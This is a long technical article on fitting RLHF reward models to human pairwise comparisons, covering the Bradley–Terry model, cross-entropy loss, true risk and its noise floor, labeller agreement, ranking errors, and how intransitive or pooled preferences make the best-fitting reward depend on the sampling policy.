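# Empirical and true risk in training reward models on human preferences

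## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on human judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People tend to find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on a numerical scale, so the feedback usually consists of comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use a limited set of comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. They then train the language model against those scores.

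*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, now called the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

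The modern version of the method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a robot or game and chose the better clip in each pair. About 900 such choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Later work replaced the clips with text and kept most of the statistical method.

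### The data

Each comparison consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the one a labeller preferred (y⁺) and the other (y⁻). A dataset is a list of n such triples (x, y⁺, y⁻).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors and assembled 33,000 training prompts for the reward model, some submitted by users of its programming interface and some written by the contractors. Most of the responses came from language models that had already had supervised training on example answers. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

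Labellers do not always agree. Any two of the contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data gave the same answer about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes preference data from the labels in a mathematical dataset, because a preference is a judgement made under particular instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Many developers now use a prompted language model instead of a person for some or all of the labels. With either kind of labeller, it makes sense to treat the label as partly random, so the reward model has to predict the probability of each choice.

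### From a language model to a score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which the last layer converts into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a small "head" that converts the hidden state into a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, the head was a linear layer with random starting weights. The network reads the prompt x and the response y together, and its output at the final token is the score r(x, y). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method, with the outputs at all earlier tokens discarded.

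Developers differ in how much of the network they train. *OR Else* (2026) froze a language model with about a billion parameters and trained only a head of roughly one million, using 8,000 comparisons. The InstructGPT team trained a reward model with six billion parameters because it had found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The scores matter because of what the policy does with them. In the usual set-up, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

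average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the language model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

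π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

When one response to a prompt scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the lower-scoring one by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest error in a score difference can become a very large error in the policy's output.

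### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from choices, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also suits sports results. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Strengths must be positive, while the output of a neural network can be any number, so it is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁) then gives

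P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. For responses to a prompt, the assumption reads

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)).

The true reward r* is the function that scores responses and generates the labels, if one exists. The true reward of one response minus that of another is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller will prefer the first. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

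The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to r* for every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. The constant also leaves the optimal policy above unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

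Fitting a reward model this way does not require human values to be a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. The approximation is useful because it yields a simple loss, but real preferences can violate it.

### The cross-entropy loss

The reward model does not know r*. It has its own score function r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that function into predictions. For a comparison in which the labeller chose y⁺, the probability that the reward model gave to this choice is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a statistical model, selects the r under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable. If the labels are independent of one another given the prompts and responses, the probability of all n choices together is the product

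σ(r(x₁, y₁⁺) − r(x₁, y₁⁻)) × … × σ(r(xₙ, yₙ⁺) − r(xₙ, yₙ⁻)),

where the subscripts now number the comparisons. A product of thousands of fractions is too small to be convenient. Taking its logarithm turns it into a sum, a minus sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and division by n gives an average. None of these operations changes which r comes out best. The result is

L̂(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

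Each term in the sum is the loss on one comparison. Many papers write it in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The whole procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

Lambert points out that the logarithm must be taken before averaging. Suppose one reward model gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the human choices in two comparisons, while another gives 0.5 to both. Their average probabilities are the same, but their average losses are 2.31 and 0.69, respectively, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the first model's confident mistake.

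The name "cross-entropy" comes from a slightly more general version. In the 2017 work on video clips, a label was a pair of weights on the two options: all the weight on one option if the person preferred it, and half on each if the two clips seemed equally good. (Clips that the person could not compare at all stayed out of the dataset.) If p is the predicted probability that option 1 wins and μ is the weight on option 1, the loss is

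−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p).

This is the cross-entropy between the label and the prediction. When the label is a clear choice, one of the two terms is zero and the other is −log σ(d).

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of an article, and a reward model scores summary A at 1.7 and summary B at 0.7. The score difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability that a labeller will choose A is σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller chooses A, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeller chooses B. If the two summaries had equal scores, the predicted probability would be 0.5 and the loss would be log 2 = 0.693 whichever one the labeller chose. A reward model whose average loss on new comparisons exceeds 0.693 therefore predicts worse than one that gives every response the same score.

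| Score difference | Probability given to the higher-scoring response | Loss if the labeller chooses it | Loss if the labeller chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

In every row, the two losses differ by exactly the score difference. Making the model more confident by widening that difference from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the loss by only 0.109 when the labeller agrees with the model, but raises it by 1.891 when the labeller disagrees.

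Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights. For a single comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), which is minus the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeller rejected. In the example, a labeller who chooses A pushes the difference wider with a strength of 0.269, and a labeller who chooses B pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.731. The push weakens as the reward model's scores come to fit the label, but it never reaches zero, because a larger difference in favour of the chosen response always lowers the loss on that comparison, even if the labeller chose it by mistake.

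### From the comparisons at hand to the rest

To ask how a reward model will do on other comparisons, we need a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible comparison, including its prompt, responses and label. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) draw a prompt from a fixed distribution, then a pair of responses from a distribution that depends on the prompt. They then draw the label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use a version in which both responses come from the language model before reinforcement learning.

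The expectation of a quantity is its average over a distribution, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, a loss that equals 0.313 with probability 0.8 and 1.313 with probability 0.2 has an expectation of 0.513. Comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and knowing some of them does not help predict the others. Both papers assume that the comparisons in the dataset are i.i.d., or close to it.

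Fitting a reward model also requires a reward class, the set of functions that the training procedure can choose from. If training updates only a linear head on a frozen language model, the class contains the weighted sums of one fixed set of features. Zhu and his co-authors analyse this case, with a cap on the size of the weights. If training updates the whole network, the class contains every function that some setting of its billions of weights can produce. Theoretical work usually also assumes a bound B on the absolute value of any score, which keeps the loss on a single comparison finite. We write r̂ for the member of the class with the lowest average loss on the n comparisons.

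The procedure chooses r̂ for its low loss on the n comparisons, but the reward model is needed for responses that no labeller has seen. The relevant measure is therefore L(r), the expected loss over all the comparisons that could have been collected, and a low L̂(r̂) does not by itself guarantee a low L(r̂). The two can differ noticeably in practice. The InstructGPT team found that its reward model tended to overfit after a single pass through the data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) sets out to explain two problems, one of which is that the loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after the first pass. Most developers now stop after one pass for this reason. Stopping early is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how high the expected loss could still be, given the number of comparisons, the reward class and the average training loss.

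## True risk: the expected loss over all comparisons

Statisticians call the expected loss L(r) the true risk, or population risk, of the reward model r. Written out, it is

L(r) = E[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

where the expectation E runs over every comparison that the data collection could have produced. For a given r it is a single number, but nobody can compute it exactly, since that would take every possible prompt, pair of responses and label.

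It helps to separate the label from the pair. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two responses in the order in which the labeller sees them, let p be the probability that a labeller prefers y₁, and let q = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) be the reward model's prediction of p. Averaging the loss over the labeller's two possible choices gives

L(r) = E[−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

where the expectation now runs over prompts and pairs only. This formula does not require the labellers to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any p between 0 and 1 will do.

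### What "true" refers to

A reward model's true risk depends on how the comparisons are collected. The prompts, responses, pairings and labels all vary at random, and changing the distribution of any of them can change the true risk even if the model stays the same.

Prompts come from a mixture of users and tasks. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 46% of the 40,476 comparisons come from general requests, 12% from scientific and technical subjects, 22% from programming and 20% from languages other than English. A reward model that is bad at judging code would have a lower true risk if the mixture contained less code.

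The expected loss depends on which language model produced the responses, so Ackermann and colleagues write that model's policy as a superscript on the expected loss. The choice of policy can determine which preferences the data reveals. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the values that 15,000 people in five countries preferred in chatbot answers with the values that 21 language models expressed. When a model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Some grieving users, for example, want an answer that draws on their faith. A reward model could have a very low true risk on independently written answers without having learned this preference,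 because labellers would rarely get the chance to choose such an answer.

True risk also depends on which responses are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels can become noisy when the two responses are too similar. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ChatGPT users compared answers written with and without access to their stored personal details. The researchers generated 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences that the stored details could explain. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose comparing responses to different prompts. They prove, under assumptions about how true rewards vary, that such pairs differ more in reward on average, so labellers pick the better response more often. Choosing pairs in these ways makes labels more predictable, and can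 therefore lower a reward model's true risk even when the model stays the same.

Finally, the labels depend on who gives them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual idealisation, in which p is the share of a population that prefers y₁ and each label is the choice of one random member. Sun and his co-authors show one way to derive the Bradley–Terry model from this. They assume that each labeller adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and always gives the same answer to the same question. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across labellers, p equals σ of the difference in true reward.

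Real labellers do not always repeat their own judgements. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in only 51 of 75 cases (68%). The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the randomness in labels comes from inconsistency within each person. Labelling companies may differ too. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators mostly called one response clearly better, while annotators at the company that handled the multilingual data gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the annotators' training or the easier prompts explain the difference.

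L(r) measures only how well r predicts such labels, so it can be low even if r has not captured what people value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who prefers a longer response because it appears more helpful. If most labellers do this, a reward model that favours length can have a lower true risk than one that ignores it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models that learn to exploit surface cues of this kind. These cues predict the chosen response in the distribution behind the dataset, so more comparisons from that distribution would only confirm that they are predictive. The paper instead gives the training pairs unequal weights and retrains, which in effect changes the distribution.

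### The noise floor

The expected loss on a pair has a part that no reward model can remove. Define the entropy of the label as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is 0 when every labeller makes the same choice and reaches its maximum, log 2 = 0.693, when they split evenly. Adding and subtracting H(p) gives

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

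The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the labellers' probabilities to the reward model's. This is the standard identity that divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy, which *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) also uses for preference learning. Averaging over prompts and pairs splits the true risk in two:

L(r) = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The first term, the noise floor, does not contain r, so neither a larger network nor more training data can lower it. The second term is never negative and is zero only if q = p on essentially every pair, so finding the best reward function means matching q to p. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls the randomness behind the first term aleatoric uncertainty, in contrast to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

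Suppose that p = 0.731 for every pair, as when one response in each pair has a true reward one point higher than the other. The floor is 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582. A reward model that gives all responses the same score has a true risk of 0.693, so its divergence is 0.111 nats, and no reward model can improve on it by more than that. A held-out loss of 0.6 is therefore close to the best possible for these pairs, even though it may look poor without the floor for comparison.

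The floor also depends on the reward model's inputs. Differences in labellers' tastes make labels unpredictable only if the input doesn't identify the labeller. With the labeller's identity or history as an extra input, an ideal model could predict some of the disagreement, and only the rest would count as noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does something like this by adding a user's stored details to the prompt and response.

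Developers often train on the majority vote of several labellers, which also changes the floor. If 73.1% of labellers prefer y₁, the majority of three independent labellers will prefer it 82.2% of the time. The floor for predicting the vote is 0.468 instead of 0.582, and the score difference that matches the votes is 1.53 instead of 1. A reward model trained on these votes learns to predict the majority's choice, so its scores exaggerate the preferences of individual labellers.

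A reward model may fail to recognise a contested pair even when it is trained on all the individual labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained some reward models on majority votes and others on all the individual labels. Both kinds were about as decisive on pairs that divided the labellers as on pairs where the labellers agreed. In one of their datasets, the majority-vote model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 when labellers agreed. The same prediction on an evenly split pair would add about 0.2 to the minimum achievable expected loss, which is already highest for an even split. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, conclude more generally that, when people disagree, a judge who reports only a flat verdict scores worse than one who reports the true probability. Under the logarithmic loss, a prediction of 0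 or 1 has an infinite expected loss if even one labeller in a thousand chooses otherwise.

### Estimating the floor from agreement

Nobody observes p directly, but repeated labels carry information about it. If two labellers judge a pair independently, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Let A be the average of this quantity over all pairs. It determines the average of p(1 − p), but the noise floor is the average of H(p), which can differ between datasets with the same A. Entropy rises steeply as p(1 − p) moves away from zero and more slowly after that. For a given A, the floor is therefore highest when all pairs are equally contested, and lowest when every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip:

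2(1 − A) log 2 ≤ noise floor ≤ H(½ + ½√(2A − 1)).

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they always agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, 54% of pairs would be evenly split, and the minimum true risk would be 0.54 × 0.693 = 0.374. If every pair were equally contested, each contractor would choose the more popular response with probability 0.839, and the minimum would be 0.441. Both calculations assume that contractors chose independently between two options.

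| Two labellers agree | Lowest possible floor | Highest possible floor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| 68% | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.374 | 0.441 |
| 80% | 0.277 | 0.352 |
| 90% | 0.139 | 0.207 |

An agreement rate of 73% is easy to confuse with a 73% majority, but two labellers agree only 61% of the time when p = 0.731 for every pair.

Agreement rates vary fairly widely across recent papers. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 pairs, and compared this with a range of 60–75%. Taken at face value, 80% agreement puts the floor on the true risk between 0.28 and 0.35, and the lower range puts it between 0.35 and 0.59. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of repeated choices matched, which would imply a floor of 0.44 to 0.50 from individual inconsistency alone. That figure comes from 75 comparisons by ten people, so the true rate could easily be ten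 points higher or lower.

Most of these rates need some care, because the labellers could also declare a tie. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked people and AI judges to compare AI-generated research ideas. Human annotators gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Treating the remaining 90% as the agreement rate would put the floor between 0.14 and 0.21. If the annotators had been forced to choose and had settled every tie with a coin toss, they would have agreed at most 67% of the time, and the floor would have been at least 0.46. The same judgements can give floors that differ by a factor of two or more, and the higher one is relevant to a reward model that trains on forced choices.

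AI judges are more consistent with one another. In the same experiment, two of them gave identical verdicts 82% of the time, and *TaP* reports over 90% agreement among AI annotators. Labels from AI judges probably have a lower noise floor, but a reward model with low true risk on those labels has learned to predict an AI judge's verdicts.

Quality control also raises agreement, sometimes by construction. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure that corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but does not convert directly into A. With five labels and only two options, at least three labels must always agree, so keeping the three that agree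 most would produce perfect agreement even if every labeller chose at random. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale but still present. *Cheems* (2025) required two annotators to reach 90% agreement and to resolve their differences by discussion, so their final labels are not independent. A floor calculated from filtered or negotiated labels applies to predicting those labels, and will be too low for predicting the choices of a new person judging alone.

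Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found weighted kappas of only 0.268 and 0.389. Labellers preferred opposite responses in 39% and 24% of pairs, even after excluding pairs in which no labeller had more than a slight preference. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous requests and individual taste, such as preferences about answer length, and relatively little to mistakes. Better training for labellers would not remove differences in taste, but clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, improved its instructions and raised the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons from 63% to 75%.

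More labels per pair would narrow the range between the two bounds, but one extra label is not enough. Three labellers who choose independently between two options are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the unanimity rate depends on the same average of p(1 − p) as the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 73% implies a unanimity rate of 59.5% whether or not the pairs are equally contested. *TripScore* (2025), which rates AI travel plans, assumes that annotators are equally reliable on every item. It infers from a pairwise agreement of 71.7% that each annotator matches the underlying truth 83.9% of the time, and finds that the implied rate of three-way agreement is close to the observed 59.0%. Because its labels have three categories, the pairwise rate does not fully determine the three-way rate, but the match is only weak evidence that all items are equally difficult. With two options,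 it takes at least four labels per pair to begin to distinguish a mix of easy and hard pairs from uniformly contested ones.

Few datasets have that many labels per pair. MultiPref has four, and the Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues has at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per pair. But in one of them, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are reward models, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) explains.

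If we estimate p for each pair by the fraction of labellers who chose y₁ and then average the entropies of those fractions, the result is too low on average. Li and colleagues show that the fraction itself is unbiased, with variance p(1 − p)/m for m labels. With two labels per pair and 73% agreement, this method gives 0.27 × 0.693 = 0.187 nats, half the lowest value that the agreement rate allows. Ten labels reduce the shortfall to roughly 0.05 nats for moderately contested pairs, which is still noticeable when the whole range of possible improvement may be 0.1 nats.

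### Ranking errors, reward errors and regret

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the labeller chose. The remaining share is the misranking rate. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, accuracy does not depend on the size of the score difference.

In this example, 73.1% of labellers again prefer the better response in each pair. One reward model always puts that response ahead by 1 point, and another always puts it ahead by 5. Both misrank 26.9% of comparisons, but their true risks are 0.58 and 1.35. A third model always puts the worse response ahead by 0.1. It misranks 73.1% of comparisons, yet its true risk is 0.72, lower than that of the second model, which always puts the better response ahead.

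The misranking rate also has a minimum, the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p, because even the true reward function mispredicts the label when a labeller makes the less popular choice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from a simulated Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ranking. In numerical examples by Sun and colleagues, the share of labels that match the true order rises from 67% to 84% as labellers become more discerning or the responses become more varied.

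The agreement rate between two labellers is a lower bound on the best attainable accuracy, though people sometimes treat it as the ceiling. A reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a random labeller at least as often as a second random labeller would. At 73% agreement, the best attainable accuracy is between 73% and 84%, and it is 84% if all pairs are equally contested. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% accuracy on pairs where participants had stated a strong preference, and participants repeated such preferences 73.9% of the time. The two figures are close, but that doesn't show whether the model has much room to improve.

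The error in the reward values is a third quantity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a small mean squared error in the scores guarantees a small error in the predicted preferences and, up to a constant factor, controls the expected Bradley–Terry loss. A small error in the predicted preferences does not guarantee a small error in the scores, because comparisons give little information about how much better a response is once nearly everyone prefers it. If the true difference between two responses is 8 and the reward model puts it at 12, the divergence is only 0.001, since labellers are almost unanimous either way. The same error of 4 gives a divergence of 1.325 when the true difference is 0 and the model puts it at 4.

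A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns, on average, than the best available policy. Sun and colleagues argue that ordering responses correctly is enough for some uses, such as generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The models with differences of 1 and 5 would then lead to the same choices. But under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and β = 1, the first multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 and the second by 148. Regret also depends on how the reward model scores the trained policy's responses, which may be rare among the comparisons that define L(r).

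## Which reward function minimises true risk

With unlimited comparisons and a perfect training procedure, developers would get the reward function with the lowest true risk. More data can bring the fitted model closer to this function but cannot change which function it is. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the function equals r* up to a constant. If it does not, the function is a compromise that depends partly on how developers collect comparisons.

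### One pair at a time

Take a single pair. Labellers prefer y₁ with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is

(q − p)/(q(1 − q)).

The expected loss decreases as q rises towards p and increases once q passes p, so its only minimum is at q = p. A loss with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

Some natural-looking losses lack this property. Suppose the loss is 1 − q when the labeller chooses y₁ and q otherwise. Its expectation is p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q. For p = 0.731, the expected loss is 0.393 at q = p and falls to 0.269 at q = 1, so training would push the reward model towards certainty about any response that most labellers prefer.

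The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to the score difference d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when d = log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the labellers' odds. For a 90% preference, the best difference is 2.20. A unanimous preference has no best difference, because the loss keeps falling as d grows.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds on every pair equal the difference in true reward, so r* minimises the expected loss on every pair and its true risk equals the noise floor. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the version of this result for a finite set of items. If we replace every observed win count with its expected value, maximum likelihood returns the true strengths exactly.

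Other functions reach the same minimum, but only if they have the same score differences. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, this means

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number for each prompt. The constant has no effect on the optimal policy from RLHF with a KL penalty, as we saw earlier. It does make scores on different prompts incomparable: a 3 on one prompt need not be better than a 2 on another. The cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues propose would tie the prompts together and leave only one constant for the whole dataset.

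### What the comparisons leave open

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, minimising true risk recovers the true probabilities only on pairs that labellers actually compare. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and labellers only ever compare A with B and C with D. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B does not change the true risk, but it matters to the policy because it raises A and B relative to C and D.

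Comparing B with C as well would fix the problem if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The difference in reward between A and C would then be the sum of two known differences. If 73.1% of labellers prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, the implied preference for A over C is σ(2), or 88.1%. Labellers never compare A with C directly, so the accuracy of this figure depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

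A language model gives every string of tokens some chance of appearing unless developers truncate its output probabilities, so in principle any two responses could be compared. But a pair that turns up once in a trillion comparisons adds almost nothing to L(r), so a reward model can be badly wrong about that pair and still have a true risk very close to the minimum.

### When no reward function fits

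Scores can match the labellers' probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of responses. Otherwise, some divergence between the predicted and true probabilities remains, and minimising true risk spreads it over the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss weights each pair's divergence by how often the pair occurs. The minimiser is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the labellers' preferences under those weights.

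Suppose labellers compare three responses and prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 90% of the time. The log-odds around this loop add up to 6.59 instead of zero. The noise floor is H(0.9) = 0.325 whatever the weights, because labellers disagree equally often on every pair.

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the three pairs come up equally often. By symmetry, true risk is lowest when all three responses have the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% on every pair and has a true risk of 0.693, the same as a model that has learned nothing, even though each label can be predicted with 90% accuracy.

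Now suppose that 80% of comparisons are between a and b, while the other two pairs account for 10% each. Let the scores be s for a, 0 for c and −s for b. The slope of the true risk is zero when

0.8(σ(2s) − 0.9) + 0.1(σ(s) − 0.1) = 0,

which gives s = 0.78.

| | Labellers | Fit with equal weights | Fit with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| b beats c | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
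| c beats a | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| True risk | 0.325 (floor) | 0.693 | 0.493 |

The second fit has a lower true risk because it is nearly right about a and b, the pair with the largest weight in the average. It ranks a above c and c above b, and labellers disagree with both orderings 90% of the time. Moving the large weight to b and c would put b first, and moving it to c and a would put c first. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the ranking. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the second fit multiplies the odds of a against c by about 2,500, although most labellers prefer c.

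A 90% cycle is an extreme case. A person with a consistent ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a loop, so for a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that reaches this limit. One person ranks the responses a, b, c; another b, c, a; and the third c, a, b. Each preference in the loop then has a two-thirds majority. With equal weights, the true risk is again 0.693, but the floor is 0.637, so the misfit adds only 0.057 nats. With the 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 weights, the scores are 0.28, 0 and −0.28, so the weights still determine which response comes first.

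### The best fit depends on the sampling policy

The weights in the example could easily come from a language model. A policy that writes a 47% of the time, b 47% and c 6% produces exactly these proportions when we draw both responses independently and discard identical pairs.

Munos and colleagues study this kind of sampling. Let π be the policy that generates both responses. If r can take any values, the slope of the true risk with respect to the score of one response y is

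π(y) × average over z from π of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)].

At the minimum this slope is zero, so the reward model correctly predicts how often y beats a random response from π. Its predictions against individual opponents can still all be wrong, as long as the errors cancel. In the cycle, labellers prefer a to a random response 66.5% of the time, if we count a comparison of a with itself as half a win. The fitted model gives the same 66.5% because it underestimates how often a beats b and overestimates how often a beats c.

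Their theorem follows from this cancellation. Suppose the best fit under π is wrong about y against some opponent y′. If a new policy makes y′ more common and halves the probability of every other response, the errors for y no longer cancel, so the old scores are not optimal under the new policy. So whenever the Bradley–Terry fit is wrong about any pair, another policy with the same set of possible responses has a different best fit. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and scores are unrestricted, there are no errors to cancel, and the score differences are the same under every such policy.

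The paper proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs a probability directly. This model can match p on every pair, so in the 90% cycle its true risk could fall to 0.325. It doesn't provide a single score to maximise, so the paper's goal is instead a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A preference model trained on limited data can still depend on the sampling policy, because it will be more accurate on pairs that appear often in its training data.

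### Pooled labellers and the Borda count

The condition on win rates also determines how the reward function ranks responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell consider labels that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to another response.

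Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward function minimising true risk gives a higher score to the response with the higher Borda count. At the minimum, the Borda count of y equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the opponents z, and this average rises with r(y).

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but every labeller prefers B to C, so B has the highest average win rate, at 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If all pairs come up equally often, the scores that minimise true risk are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. A reward model with these scores ranks B first and predicts that 42% of labellers prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%.

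The order of A and B depends on how often C appears, even if nobody changes their mind about A or B. If the sampling policy writes A and B equally often, A comes first when C makes up less than 20% of responses. Halpern and colleagues connect this to language models' tendency to write many versions of the same answer, each of which acts as an extra candidate. Twenty rewordings of C would help B in the same way as a policy that wrote C twenty times as often.

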